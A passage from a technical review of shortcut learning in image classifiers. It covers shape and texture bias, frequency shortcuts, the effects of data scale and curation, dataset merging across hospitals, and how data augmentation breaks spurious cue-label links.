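| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was removed, but only 28% when the finer shuffle broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. A modern training recipe, with longer training and stronger augmentation, raised the 28% figure to 62%, so much of this weakness does not come from convolution itself.

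However, the columns are not directly comparable. The team measured that the shuffle left 18% of the shape information, while the filter left about half of the texture. A network that relied equally on shape and texture would therefore lose more from the shuffle.

Shuffling also creates artificial lines where the tiles meet. To test the effect of these lines, the team drew an 8 × 8 grid on photographs without moving any tiles. The lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's score to 54%, while shuffling reduced it to 7%. Some of the apparent reliance on local shape is therefore sensitivity to lines. The benefit of the modern recipe still seems to be real, because the score with that recipe was similar with the lines alone (55%) but much higher after shuffling (34%).

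The results also conflict less with BagNet than the papers' titles suggest. A 33-pixel patch fits inside a 37-pixel tile at only 5 of 37 positions in each direction, or about 2% of all positions, so the finer shuffle would disturb nearly all the evidence BagNet-33 uses, including the fingers and beaks. Both sets of experiments indicate that ImageNet networks depend heavily on local detail. Part of the disagreement is about whether to call that detail texture or local shape.

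### Scoring shape and texture separately

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested whether people can recognise both the shape and the texture in the cue-conflict images. Participants identified the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. In one image, a keyboard is practically invisible after being repainted with elephant skin. When convolutional networks could choose from all the ImageNet classes, they gave the shape class for 4% of the images on average and the texture class for 21%, so about three-quarters of their answers matched neither.

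The shape-bias formula excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A network that gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture 2% therefore has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that scores 80% and 20%. Shape bias can also rise merely because a network has become worse at recognising texture.

Kim and colleagues therefore built a new test, REFINED-BIAS, which presents shape and texture separately. It contains 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses and iPods, and appear as white contour lines on black. The other ten have a distinctive surface, such as strawberries and cheetahs, and appear as rearranged patches from inside the object. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

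The score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the correct class's rank among all the classes the network could choose. A class ranked first scores 1, second 0.5 and hundredth 0.01. A ResNet-50 with basic training scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture. Texture therefore makes up about half of the combined score, compared with 78% of the network's shape and texture answers on the cue-conflict images. The team agrees with Burgert and colleagues that the network does not depend strongly on texture.

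The new test's two scores come from different classes, so they measure what a network can recognise from each cue alone, not which cue it uses for a photograph that contains both. The results also depend on the choice of classes. When the team used less distinctive classes, the expected effects of shape-oriented training were no longer statistically significant.

Kim and colleagues also criticise the suppression test for not fully accounting for fine-grained texture and for relying on ratios. They compared it with REFINED-BIAS on four groups of ResNet-50s whose training should have increased their use of shape, for example by distorting textures. REFINED-BIAS showed an increase in all four groups, but the suppression test did not do so reliably. This counts against the suppression test only if the training worked as intended, which the comparison assumes. The objection to ratios also seems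 weaker here than for cue conflict. The suppression test divides by accuracy on unaltered photographs, which was between 86% and 95% for every network, so dividing by it cannot obscure large differences in ability.

REFINED-BIAS gives clearer evidence on how architecture limits the use of shape. BagNet-9 scored 0.05 for shape, BagNet-33 scored 0.24 and ResNet-152 scored 0.64. Across the convolutional networks, the rank correlation between receptive field size and shape score was 0.94. The networks also differ in depth and other ways, but a network can hardly learn an outline that never fits in its receptive field.

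### Texture and frequency shortcuts in photographs

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, looked for texture reliance in unaltered photographs. They first ran networks on 362,880 images of pure texture, in 56 types, and recorded which objects the networks predicted. ResNet-50 often classified a grid as a window screen, for example. They then labelled each ImageNet photograph with the texture type whose typical predictions best matched the network's output for that photograph. Accuracy was up to about 66 percentage points higher on photographs with the usual texture for their class.

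This gap probably overstates the effect, because the texture labels come from the network's own output. If a network mistakes a cat for a window screen, the method will tend to label the photograph "grid", and the error will then seem to come from the texture. The labels do contain some information about the photographs, since people who chose from four textures agreed with the labels 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

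Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, studied frequency shortcuts, which are harder to see. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns, each with a frequency defined by the spacing and direction of its stripes. Widely spaced stripes make up the broad layout, and closely spaced ones make up edges and surface detail. A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to recognise a class, and it usually corresponds to a texture.

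To find such sets, the team divided the frequencies into blocks, kept a random 60% of the blocks and removed the rest from a sample of training images. They measured the network's loss on each class for many such random selections, then started another round from the best selections for each class, using smaller blocks. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remained, since 0.6 to the sixth power is about 0.047.

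The most extreme case was the class "window screen". ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the complete test images but 94% of the images that kept only the selected frequencies, so the rest of the image apparently made the class harder to recognise. However, the 94% counts only images that do show window screens. If the filtering leaves a grid-like pattern in images of any class, the network might call many other filtered images window screens too.

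Wang and colleagues found frequency shortcuts in vision transformers as well as convolutional networks. CCT, the transformer-based model with the most frequency shortcuts, was about as accurate as ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and more accurate on photographs corrupted by noise, blur and other distortions (57.7% against 48.9%). A network can evidently learn a frequency shortcut and still learn other features of the same class.

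### Vision transformers and training recipes

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each one into a list of numbers that usually includes a code for its position. In each layer, an operation called attention calculates how relevant every patch is to every other patch and updates each patch with a weighted average of information from all of them. Attention can relate opposite corners of an image in the first layer, whereas a 3 × 3 convolutional filter covers only a block of nine pixels. Transformers could therefore plausibly rely more on overall shape than convolutional networks do.

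Comparing transformers with convolutional networks is difficult because transformers usually have newer training recipes too. In the suppression test, ViT, an early vision transformer, kept 64% of its accuracy when local shape was suppressed. The basic ResNet-50 kept 28%, but a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%. Most of ViT's apparent advantage therefore disappears when the convolutional network also gets modern training.

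Kim and colleagues warn against comparing the two families directly, since their standard convolutional networks trained only with random cropping and their transformers had stronger augmentation. Their results for differently trained ResNet-50s allow a fairer comparison:

| Model | Training | Shape score | Texture score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random cropping only | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50 | A modern recipe | 0.83 | 0.67 |
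| ViT-B | Stronger augmentation | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Swin-B | Stronger augmentation | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CMT-B | Stronger augmentation | 0.89 | 0.62 |

With a modern training recipe, ResNet-50 did better than ViT-B on both cues. The two transformers with higher shape scores than ViT-B add some local processing. Swin restricts attention to small windows that shift from layer to layer, and CMT combines attention with convolution. A model can therefore be sensitive to shape and still use convolution, and some local processing may even help.

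Architecture may still make some difference. DeiT and Swin kept 73% and 71% of their accuracy without local shape, compared with 65% for ConvNeXtV2, the best of the convolutional networks. But they had about three times as many parameters as ConvNeXtV2, so size could explain part of the gap. MobileNetV3 kept only 22% despite a long, modern training recipe. CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with their captions, kept 76% and came closest to people. It learned from 400 million image-caption pairs, so its result can't be credited to attention alone.

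Two smaller studies found no general advantage for transformers. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) removed the texture from small photographs but kept some of their edges. On these images, a vision transformer retained 8 to 11 percentage points less of its accuracy than a second convolutional network did, although it should have recognised them better if it relied more on shape.

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) planted artificial cues in the position and brightness of parts of the training images. Convolutional networks with low learning rates (small training steps) tended not to rely completely on these cues. Vision transformers, especially those without position codes, almost entirely ignored the real content of the images. A transformer may therefore depend less on texture than a convolutional network but be at least as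 likely to learn other shortcuts.

### When texture is a shortcut

Texture is a shortcut cue only if it stops predicting the label where people use the model. A zebra's stripes are a texture, but they identify zebras in almost any photograph. In the tests by Burgert and colleagues, zebra, guacamole and stone wall were among the classes that depended least on local shape, which is reasonable for things that people also recognise by their surface. The fingers that indicate a tench, however, are a shortcut cue even in ordinary photographs, because a tench in a lake has no fingers around it.

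Cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin, do not occur in practice, so they cannot show whether a texture is a shortcut. Tests on different kinds of real images are more informative. Wang and colleagues divided the ImageNet classes into those with frequency shortcuts and those without. Networks were more accurate on the classes with shortcuts when tested on new photographs and on photographs with added noise or blur, but less accurate on those classes when tested on cartoons, paintings and toys. The same texture can be an intended feature for a model that sorts photographs and a shortcut for one that also has to recognise drawings.

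Which features are useful also depends on the field. In a second experiment, Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical and five satellite or aerial datasets, and repeated the suppression tests. Because the datasets had different numbers of classes, they rescaled the results so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant accuracy on the original images.

Most of the medical models lost a lot of accuracy without colour. The exception was the chest X-ray model, whose images were already grey. Models for tissue slides and blood cells also lost a moderate amount without texture. The satellite models depended more on texture than models in the other fields, and less on local shape than models for ordinary photographs. Farmland and housing look like repeating patterns from above, so texture is a sensible feature for recognising them. Removing colour also noticeably reduced the satellite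 models' accuracy.

These results measure how much models rely on colour or texture in images from the same datasets, but not whether those cues would still predict the label at another hospital or in another region. A model that depends on the stain colour of a tissue slide might be using a real sign of disease or an effect of how one laboratory prepares its slides.

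## What more data removes and what it does not

A classifier for tissue slides could learn stain colour as a shortcut for two reasons. The diseased slides in a small dataset may happen to be darker than the healthy ones, or the laboratory that prepared most of the diseased slides may use a darker stain. Collecting more slides from the same laboratories would remove an accidental link between colour and disease, but not one caused by a laboratory's darker stain.

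### Chance correlations and systematic ones

Suppose each of n images has a label and d features that have nothing to do with the label, such as the brightness of one corner. The true correlation between each feature and the label is zero. In a sample of n images, the measured correlation scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and with many features some will land far from zero by luck. The largest of the d correlations, ignoring its sign, is roughly:

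√(2 ln(d) / n)

For d = 1,000, this is about 0.37 with 100 images and 0.004 with a million. The expression is the leading term of a result that Fan, Shao and Zhou proved in *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015), and it slightly overestimates the typical value. For 1,000 independent features and 100 images, their fuller formula gives about 0.34.

The number of features matters much less than the number of images, because it appears inside a logarithm. Increasing the features from 1,000 to a million would raise the largest chance correlation at 100 images only from 0.37 to 0.53. But a model can combine features, and combinations fit the labels better by chance than single features do.

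A systematic correlation comes from how people collect the images, so it does not shrink as n grows. In the earlier example of cows and camels, 95% of the animals stand on their usual background, which gives a correlation of 0.9 between background and animal. The table shows what happens if the photographer keeps taking pictures in the same way.

| Photographs | Largest chance correlation among 1,000 irrelevant features | Correlation between background and animal | Animals on the unusual background |
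|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.037 | 0.9 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.9 | 50,000 |

A model can learn a cue even when its correlation with the class is low across the whole dataset. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes experiments in which researchers added an artificial pattern to a few training images of one class. One to three such images, in datasets of 50,000 or more, were enough for networks to associate the pattern with the class. With ten equally large classes, three marked images out of 50,000 produce a correlation of only about 0.02, but the pattern still predicts the class perfectly whenever it appears.

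### Why counterexamples matter more than volume

More data of the same kind brings more counterexamples, as the last column of the table shows, but their share stays the same. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) gives a theoretical reason why the share matters. It proves that, in a two-layer network, a cue's contribution to the output early in training grows linearly with how many more images pair the cue with one class than with the other.

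In the set of 1,000 photographs, 475 cows and 25 camels stand on grass, a surplus of 450 cows. Ten times as many photographs with the same mix would leave that surplus at 45% of the data. Adding 450 camels on grass and 450 cows on sand would balance the two animals on both backgrounds and bring the dataset to only 1,900 photographs.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, compared the effect of data volume with that of counterexamples more directly. They trained networks on 40% of a dataset, choosing the images either at random or so that each combination of label and cue appeared as equally as possible. The table gives worst-group accuracy for five of their image datasets. MetaShift and NICO contain photographs whose backgrounds correlate with the label.

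| Dataset | Random 40% | Group-balanced 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 71.1% |
| UrbanCars, both cues | 16.8% | 50.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| NICO | 44.0% | 40.0% |

Balancing performed best on seven of the ten datasets in the full comparison, and two of the three exceptions were text datasets. Balancing requires someone to record the cue for every image, so the team treats it as an upper bound on what automatic selection could achieve.

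More data still helps somewhat. When Dharmasiri and colleagues trained models on smaller and smaller random subsets of Waterbirds, average accuracy stayed high but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. A random tenth of the training set contains only about six of the 56 images of waterbirds on land, too few to learn much from.

In the same experiments, subsets with identical group sizes also gave different results depending on which images the team took from each group. Choosing the most difficult images gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than choosing at random. Difficult images tend to include mislabelled and very unusual ones, so a counterexample such as a waterbird on land helps less if the bird is barely recognisable.

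More images from one source can also make a model more accurate without changing its effective robustness, which is its accuracy on images from new conditions beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) reports that in earlier experiments, models trained on only 1% of a dataset followed the same trend between these two accuracies as models trained on all of it. The larger dataset raises both accuracies but doesn't change the relationship between them.

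### Evidence from 194 CLIP-type models

Web datasets are large and varied, so they should contain many counterexamples. CLIP and similar models usually train on such data and can then classify images without further training. A developer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair", and the model picks the caption that best matches the image. Any shortcut the model uses in such a test must therefore come from pretraining.

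*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 publicly available models of this type from 16 families, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Their 24 training datasets range from 13 million to 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. The study measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which has one shortcut cue, and UrbanCars, which has two. The table shows rank correlations across the models.

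| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models did better on ImageNet but hardly better on the worst group of UrbanCars, while training data size kept most of its correlation with accuracy on that group. On UrbanCars images whose background and second object both matched the car, accuracy had a correlation of 0.52 with model size and 0.53 with data size. When both cues conflicted with the car, the correlation with model size fell to 0.16, while the correlation with data size was 0.54. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of context, which helps only when the context fits.

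Large models often also have better training data and higher image resolution, so these correlations reflect more than model size. The team therefore formed 11 groups of models that differ only in the size of the image network, and made 26 comparisons between larger and smaller models within the groups. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 percentage points higher on ImageNet but 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. It did better on ImageNet in 25 of the comparisons. On UrbanCars, its accuracy was higher in 12, lower in 13 and the same in one.

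The average loss on UrbanCars comes entirely from the SigLIP and SigLIP2 families, which were trained on Google's WebLI dataset. The nine comparisons within these families average a loss of about 15 points, while the other 17 average a gain of about 1.5 points. The comparisons also overlap, since a group of four models yields six pairs. The results are good evidence that larger models do not reliably resist shortcuts, but weak evidence that size itself makes models rely on them more.

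The correlation with data size has a similar problem. Models trained on CommonPool, a collection of unfiltered web images, reached an average worst-group accuracy of 21% on UrbanCars with 13 million samples, 41% with 128 million and 62% with about a billion. The models trained on the least data recognised only 4% of ImageNet photographs, so they may have done badly on UrbanCars because they could hardly recognise cars. With 12.8 billion samples, the UrbanCars average was no higher, at 61%, although accuracy on CelebA and ImageNet kept rising.

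Other studies of model and data size have mixed results. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models were better at telling true images of a class from misleading images that contain an associated cue. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) reports that some newer vision-language models are markedly more susceptible to such cues than older ones and attributes this to the newer models' larger training datasets. That explanation is a guess, because the newer models also differ from the older ones in other ways.

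### Curated and unfiltered web data

Curation means selecting which image-caption pairs to keep, for example by using a trained model to score how well each caption fits its image. Sarridis and colleagues report that models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B, a dataset of similar size. They attribute this gap of about 25 points to curation alone.

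That conclusion goes too far. The two figures are averages over different sets of models, and DFNDR-2B is closely tied to one model family, MobileCLIP2, whose design could explain part of the gap. DFNDR-2B also adds a step called dataset reinforcement to the filtering. Without that step, the related DFN-2B averaged only 62.8%. MetaCLIP2-2.5B, another curated dataset, averaged 49.7%, lower than the unfiltered CommonCrawl.

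DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B make a closer pair, because DataComp is filtered from the CommonPool collections. Both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA, however, the filtered data scored 81.1% and the unfiltered data 52.7%, with a similar gap on ImageNet. Filtering for captions that fit their images probably improves recognition in general, but it does not specifically select photos of country cars in cities.

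Sarridis and colleagues also compared datasets within seven groups of models that shared a family, image resolution and patch size. Models trained on larger or curated datasets tended to do better within these groups too, which is more convincing than the overall averages. But a study of finished models cannot separate the effects of changes their developers made together. Measuring each effect would require training the same model on datasets that differ only in size or only in filtering.

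The wording of the captions also affects the results. With a different set of captions, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and the correlation with data size rose from 0.41 to 0.49. Data size still had the stronger correlation.

### Misleading cues in large vision-language models

CelebA and UrbanCars cover only a few cues, which researchers chose in advance. Large vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, train on such varied data that nobody can list every cue they might have learned. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore started from a model's mistakes to find such cues.

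Researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out errors that seemed to come from a misleading cue. In one example, someone holds an umbrella in sunshine and the model answers that it is raining. For each of the 194 remaining questions, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept a question if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. This left 124 questions, each with a different cue.

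On the original images for these questions, the best of 15 models answered 37.9% correctly, compared with 40.7% for random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% means little because the team had selected questions it got wrong. The other models' low scores are more informative because they suggest that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

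Yang and colleagues also used SpuriVerse to compare ordinary data with an equally large set of synthetic counterexamples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and tested it on questions with cues absent from the fine-tuning data.

| Data for fine-tuning | Accuracy with unseen misleading cues | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% |
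| Original images with misleading cues | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic images with misleading cues | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic and ordinary questions together | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Fine-tuning on varied counterexamples more than doubled accuracy on cues absent from the fine-tuning data, while adding more of the ordinary questions made no useful difference. The test had only about 25 questions on such cues, but a Llama model with 11 billion parameters improved by a similar amount.

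However, accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 points. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models depend on shortcuts for some of their normal accuracy. Alternatively, the model may have learned a new shortcut, which is to avoid the answer suggested by the most prominent cue. That answer is wrong for every synthetic image but usually right on ordinary questions. Mixing the two kinds of data recovered about half of the loss.

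### How merging sources creates a cue

Large datasets often combine several smaller ones, which can create a shortcut cue that none of the smaller datasets contained. Suppose two hospitals each contribute X-rays from 1,000 patients, and 300 patients at hospital A have the disease but only 20 at hospital B do. A model that recognises only the hospital would score every patient from A higher than every patient from B.

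AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance. With 320 diseased and 1,680 healthy patients, there are 537,600 pairs to rank:

- In 294,000 pairs (300 × 980), the diseased patient is from A and the healthy one from B, so the model ranks them correctly.
- In 14,000 pairs (20 × 700), it is the other way round and the model ranks them wrongly.
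- In the other 229,600 pairs, both patients are from the same hospital and have the same score.

The AUROC is therefore (294,000 + 114,800) / 537,600, or about 0.76, although the model uses no signs of the disease. Within either hospital, its AUROC is 0.5. A hundred times as many X-rays from both hospitals would not change these values.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested whether this happens with real chest X-rays. They used four public datasets of 100,000 to 243,000 images each and treated each dataset as one hospital. Disease rates differ widely between the datasets. For example, 9.25% of the images in one show a collapsed lung, compared with 0.31% in another.

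The team trained one convolutional network on data from one hospital and another on data from that hospital and a second one. They tested both networks on both hospitals and measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each. Four hospitals and nine labels gave 108 settings. Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 settings, or 43%, even though that hospital was included in the test. When the team kept the total number of training images constant, the share rose to 51%, so some of the benefit in the other settings came from having more images.

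In 37 of the 47 settings with a loss, accuracy rose for patients whom the hospital shortcut would classify correctly and fell for those whom it would misclassify. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. The hospital was also easy to recognise. A network trained to identify it from an 8 × 8 pixel patch at the centre of the X-ray was right 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and could distinguish one pair of hospitals from the other pair with 99.6% accuracy.

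Adding a hospital's data nearly always improved detection of an enlarged heart but often worsened detection of pneumonia. Pneumonia is harder to recognise, so the hospital cue may have been more useful to the networks. For most diseases, performance fell more when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one.

Xing, Luo and colleagues found a similar problem in robots (*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, 2025). They fine-tuned a robot control model on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera viewpoint and instruction. When they paired one set's instruction with the other set's viewpoint, the model performed the task associated with the viewpoint, not the one in the instruction.

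Their theory describes how strongly two merged datasets link a relevant factor, such as the instruction, with an irrelevant one, such as the viewpoint. The strength ranges from 0 (no link) to 1 (a complete link). If the datasets share no values of either factor, it equals 4 / (C + 4), where C is the total variety of both factors within the two datasets, measured in bits. If each dataset has one instruction and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is complete. If each has four instructions and four viewpoints, all equally common, C is 8 and the strength falls to one third.

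This overstates what variety within each source can do. The measure falls because it divides the shared information by the total, but a viewpoint still identifies its dataset with certainty, and so narrows the possible instructions to four. Xing and colleagues also recommend overlap between the sources. If both datasets include the same viewpoints and instructions, the viewpoint no longer identifies the dataset.

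### Balancing and choosing the sources

When disease rates differ between hospitals, the usual response is to balance them. Compton and colleagues did this by removing healthy patients from the hospital with the lower rate until the rates were equal. In the example above, hospital B would keep its 20 diseased patients but only 47 of its 980 healthy ones. Knowing a patient's hospital would then no longer help predict the disease, but B would contribute 67 images instead of 1,000.

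Of the 47 settings where adding a hospital had done harm, balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45, but only 33 of these did better than a single hospital. Of the 61 settings where adding a hospital had done no harm, balancing made the result worse in 26, probably because it discarded useful images. When the team held the number of images constant, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 16% of all settings, compared with 27% otherwise.

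Some of these gains may come from a higher overall disease rate rather than from removing the shortcut. Discarding healthy patients also raises that rate, which makes a network more likely to predict disease at either hospital. Accuracy on diseased patients was often very low, so predicting disease more often could by itself raise accuracy on the worst group.

Even when disease rates are equal across hospitals, a model can still benefit from identifying the hospital. Suppose that both a disease and one hospital's scanner make lungs look whiter. A model can interpret a white lung more accurately if it first identifies the scanner, but it may then fail at a third hospital with a different scanner. Compton and colleagues cite a theoretical result of this kind to explain why equal rates do not guarantee a robust model.

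Developers can also choose more carefully which sources to add. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) studied this choice using intensive-care records from 12 hospitals and models that predict whether a patient will die. As with images, adding data from another hospital provides more examples but also makes the training data less like the patients of interest. Adding one hospital's data raised AUROC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

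To choose which hospitals to add data from, the team trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and treated the hospitals as similar if it did this poorly. For one hospital, a model trained on its own data had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUROC to 0.855 but reduced accuracy on the worst patient subgroup from 75% to 50%, though the subgroups were small. Adding data from the three least similar hospitals lowered the AUROC to 0.826. Across all pairs of hospitals, the similarity score had a correlation of only −0.30 with how well a model trained at one hospital worked at the other.

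## How data augmentation breaks the link between a cue and a label

Data augmentation randomly alters the images a developer already has during training. If an alteration changes a cue but the label stays the same, the new image is a counterexample, and the cue predicts the label less well. This avoids discarding images, as balancing the X-rays from two hospitals required, or finding new ones, as balancing a set of animal photographs would require if it had too few camels on grass.

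### Training on the average of many copies

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over n training images. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, show that training with augmentation minimises a different average:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ E_T [ L(θ, T(x_i), y_i) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, x_i is an image and y_i its label, L is the loss, and T is a random transformation such as a crop. E_T is the average over all the transformations the developer allows. At each step, the training program draws one transformation per image and updates the weights using the gradient for that copy, without ever computing the average. Over many steps, this amounts to gradient descent on R.

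This average penalises a network whose outputs differ between copies of the same image. With cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^−m), where m is the margin, a network with a margin of 4 on one copy and 0 on another has an average loss of 0.36, compared with 0.13 for a network with a margin of 2 on both. Training therefore favours invariance, meaning outputs that stay the same when the image changes. Convolution builds in equivariance to shifts only, whereas augmentation can encourage, but does not guarantee, invariance to any change that a program can make to an image.

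The theory of Chen and colleagues assumes that altered images are about as typical as the originals. When they are not, averaging still makes the result depend less on which images were in the training set, but it also adds a systematic error. *The geometry of invariant learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) relates this trade-off to how far a transformation can move an image. Larger changes do more to stop a network from memorising its examples, but they also make the data less realistic. Both papers analyse performance on new data that resembles the original training data, so a shortcut that works on such data would not count as an error.

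### Changing the cue and keeping the label true

An augmentation can remove a shortcut only if it changes the cue, so that the cue stops predicting the label, and keeps the label true of the altered image. Mirroring a photograph of a cow on grass does not remove the shortcut, because the grass is still there. Cropping the photograph to a patch of grass makes the label false, and the network then learns the shortcut directly from a picture of grass labelled "cow".

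Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, derive similar conditions from the theory of causation. They treat an image as a function f of two groups of features: h_d, which depends on the circumstances (such as the landscape), and h_y, which depends on the label (such as the animal's shape). The surest way to break the link between landscape and animal would be to take cows to the desert and photograph them there. An augmentation can replace this experiment if altering the finished image has the same effect as changing the circumstances beforehand:

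T(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(h_d′, h_y)

The new circumstances, h_d′, are random and unrelated to the label, and h_y stays as it was.

Ilse and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits. The label was whether the digit was below five, but it was wrong for a random quarter of the images, so a network that relied on shape alone could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training source and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Without augmentation, the network's accuracy was 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test images. With random changes of hue and position, its test accuracy was 74.1%, almost the maximum for shape alone. Changing the hue meets both conditions here because a digit's colour has nothing to do with its shape.

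The team chose these two augmentations from a list of ten. For each one, they trained a classifier to tell the training sources apart, and kept the augmentations that made this hardest. Using all ten instead lowered test accuracy on the coloured digits to 65.4%. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, accuracy was 58.8% with all ten and 74.9% with the selected ones.

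Random rotation alone caused a large drop in performance on PACS. A rotated horse is still a horse, so the label stays correct, but the network can no longer use the horse's usual upright posture as a cue. An augmentation should therefore preserve both the label and the features that will still predict it in other settings.

Backgrounds are difficult to augment because they can be partly informative. In wildlife photographs from fixed cameras, the exact arrangement of trees behind an animal is a shortcut cue, but the type of habitat does indicate which species are likely. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) cut out the animals and pasted them onto backgrounds from other cameras. On cameras that were not in the training set, the F1 score (a combined measure of missed animals and false detections, averaged over species) was 30.2 without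 augmentation. It rose to 34.7 when they used any background and to 36.5 when they used only backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed the species.

### What the common augmentations disturb

The table lists the main kinds of augmentation and their likely effects on different cues.

| Augmentation | Cues it disturbs | Cues it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random crop, enlarged to full size | Position, size, sometimes markers near the edge | Colour, texture |
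| Horizontal flip | Left-right position and direction | Colour, texture, background, height in the frame |
| Colour distortion or greyscale | Lighting, stain colour, colour of the background | Outlines, position, accompanying objects |
| Blur or noise | Fine texture, compression traces | Overall colour and layout, large objects |
| Style transfer | Texture and colour across the whole image | Outlines, layout, accompanying objects |
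| Erasing a random square (Cutout) | Any small cue, some of the time | Cues that cover much of the image |
| Mixing two images (MixUp, CutMix) | The appearance of objects and backgrounds | The correlation between cue and label |

None of these reliably separates a cow from its pasture. Style transfer comes closest because it can replace the texture of the grass with brushstrokes, but a network could still recognise the outline of a fence. Pasting animals onto new backgrounds breaks the link directly but requires cutting out each animal first. *ForAug* (2025) tested a similar recombination of ImageNet photographs and found that it helped smaller models less when their training already included strong standard augmentation.

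MixUp takes a weighted average of two images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Both can combine a cow with a desert, but they also mix the labels in the same proportion. As a result, applying MixUp to random pairs of images does not weaken the correlation between a cue and a label. Suppose the label y and the cue z are each +1 or −1 and have a correlation of 0.9. From two randomly chosen images, MixUp produces the label λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂ and the cue λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂. For a given λ, this multiplies the covariance of label and cue, and the variance of each, by λ² + (1 − λ)². The factor cancels, so the correlation is still 0.9. Mixing images with the same label but different backgrounds would lower it.

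Gao and colleagues found that MixUp and CutMix sometimes reduced accuracy on new sources, possibly because they distort useful features too. The team got its best result on tissue slides, where the stain colour varied between hospitals. Randomly changing the stain colours gave 90.5% accuracy at a new hospital, compared with 75.3% for the best other method. The gain was much smaller for a large pretrained CLIP model, which improved from 96.0% to 97.1%.

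They also proved that, for linear models, an augmentation that leaves the cue unchanged does not improve performance on new sources if each training source has unlimited images. Such an augmentation makes the model ignore random variation, which it would learn to ignore anyway with enough data. In simulations with few images, these augmentations did help, because they stopped the model from memorising individual examples.

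### How often the cue has to change

An augmentation can meet both conditions and still fail because the program applies it too rarely. Suppose that two classes are equally common and that colour alone predicts the label 95% of the time. The developer turns a random 20% of the training images grey. A rule based on colour can only guess on these, so its accuracy falls to:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

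If a rule based on shape is right 90% of the time, it now beats the colour rule. But the network can do better by using colour on colour images and shape on grey ones, which gives an accuracy of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 90% = 94%.

| Share of images turned grey | Colour rule | Colour if available, otherwise shape | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
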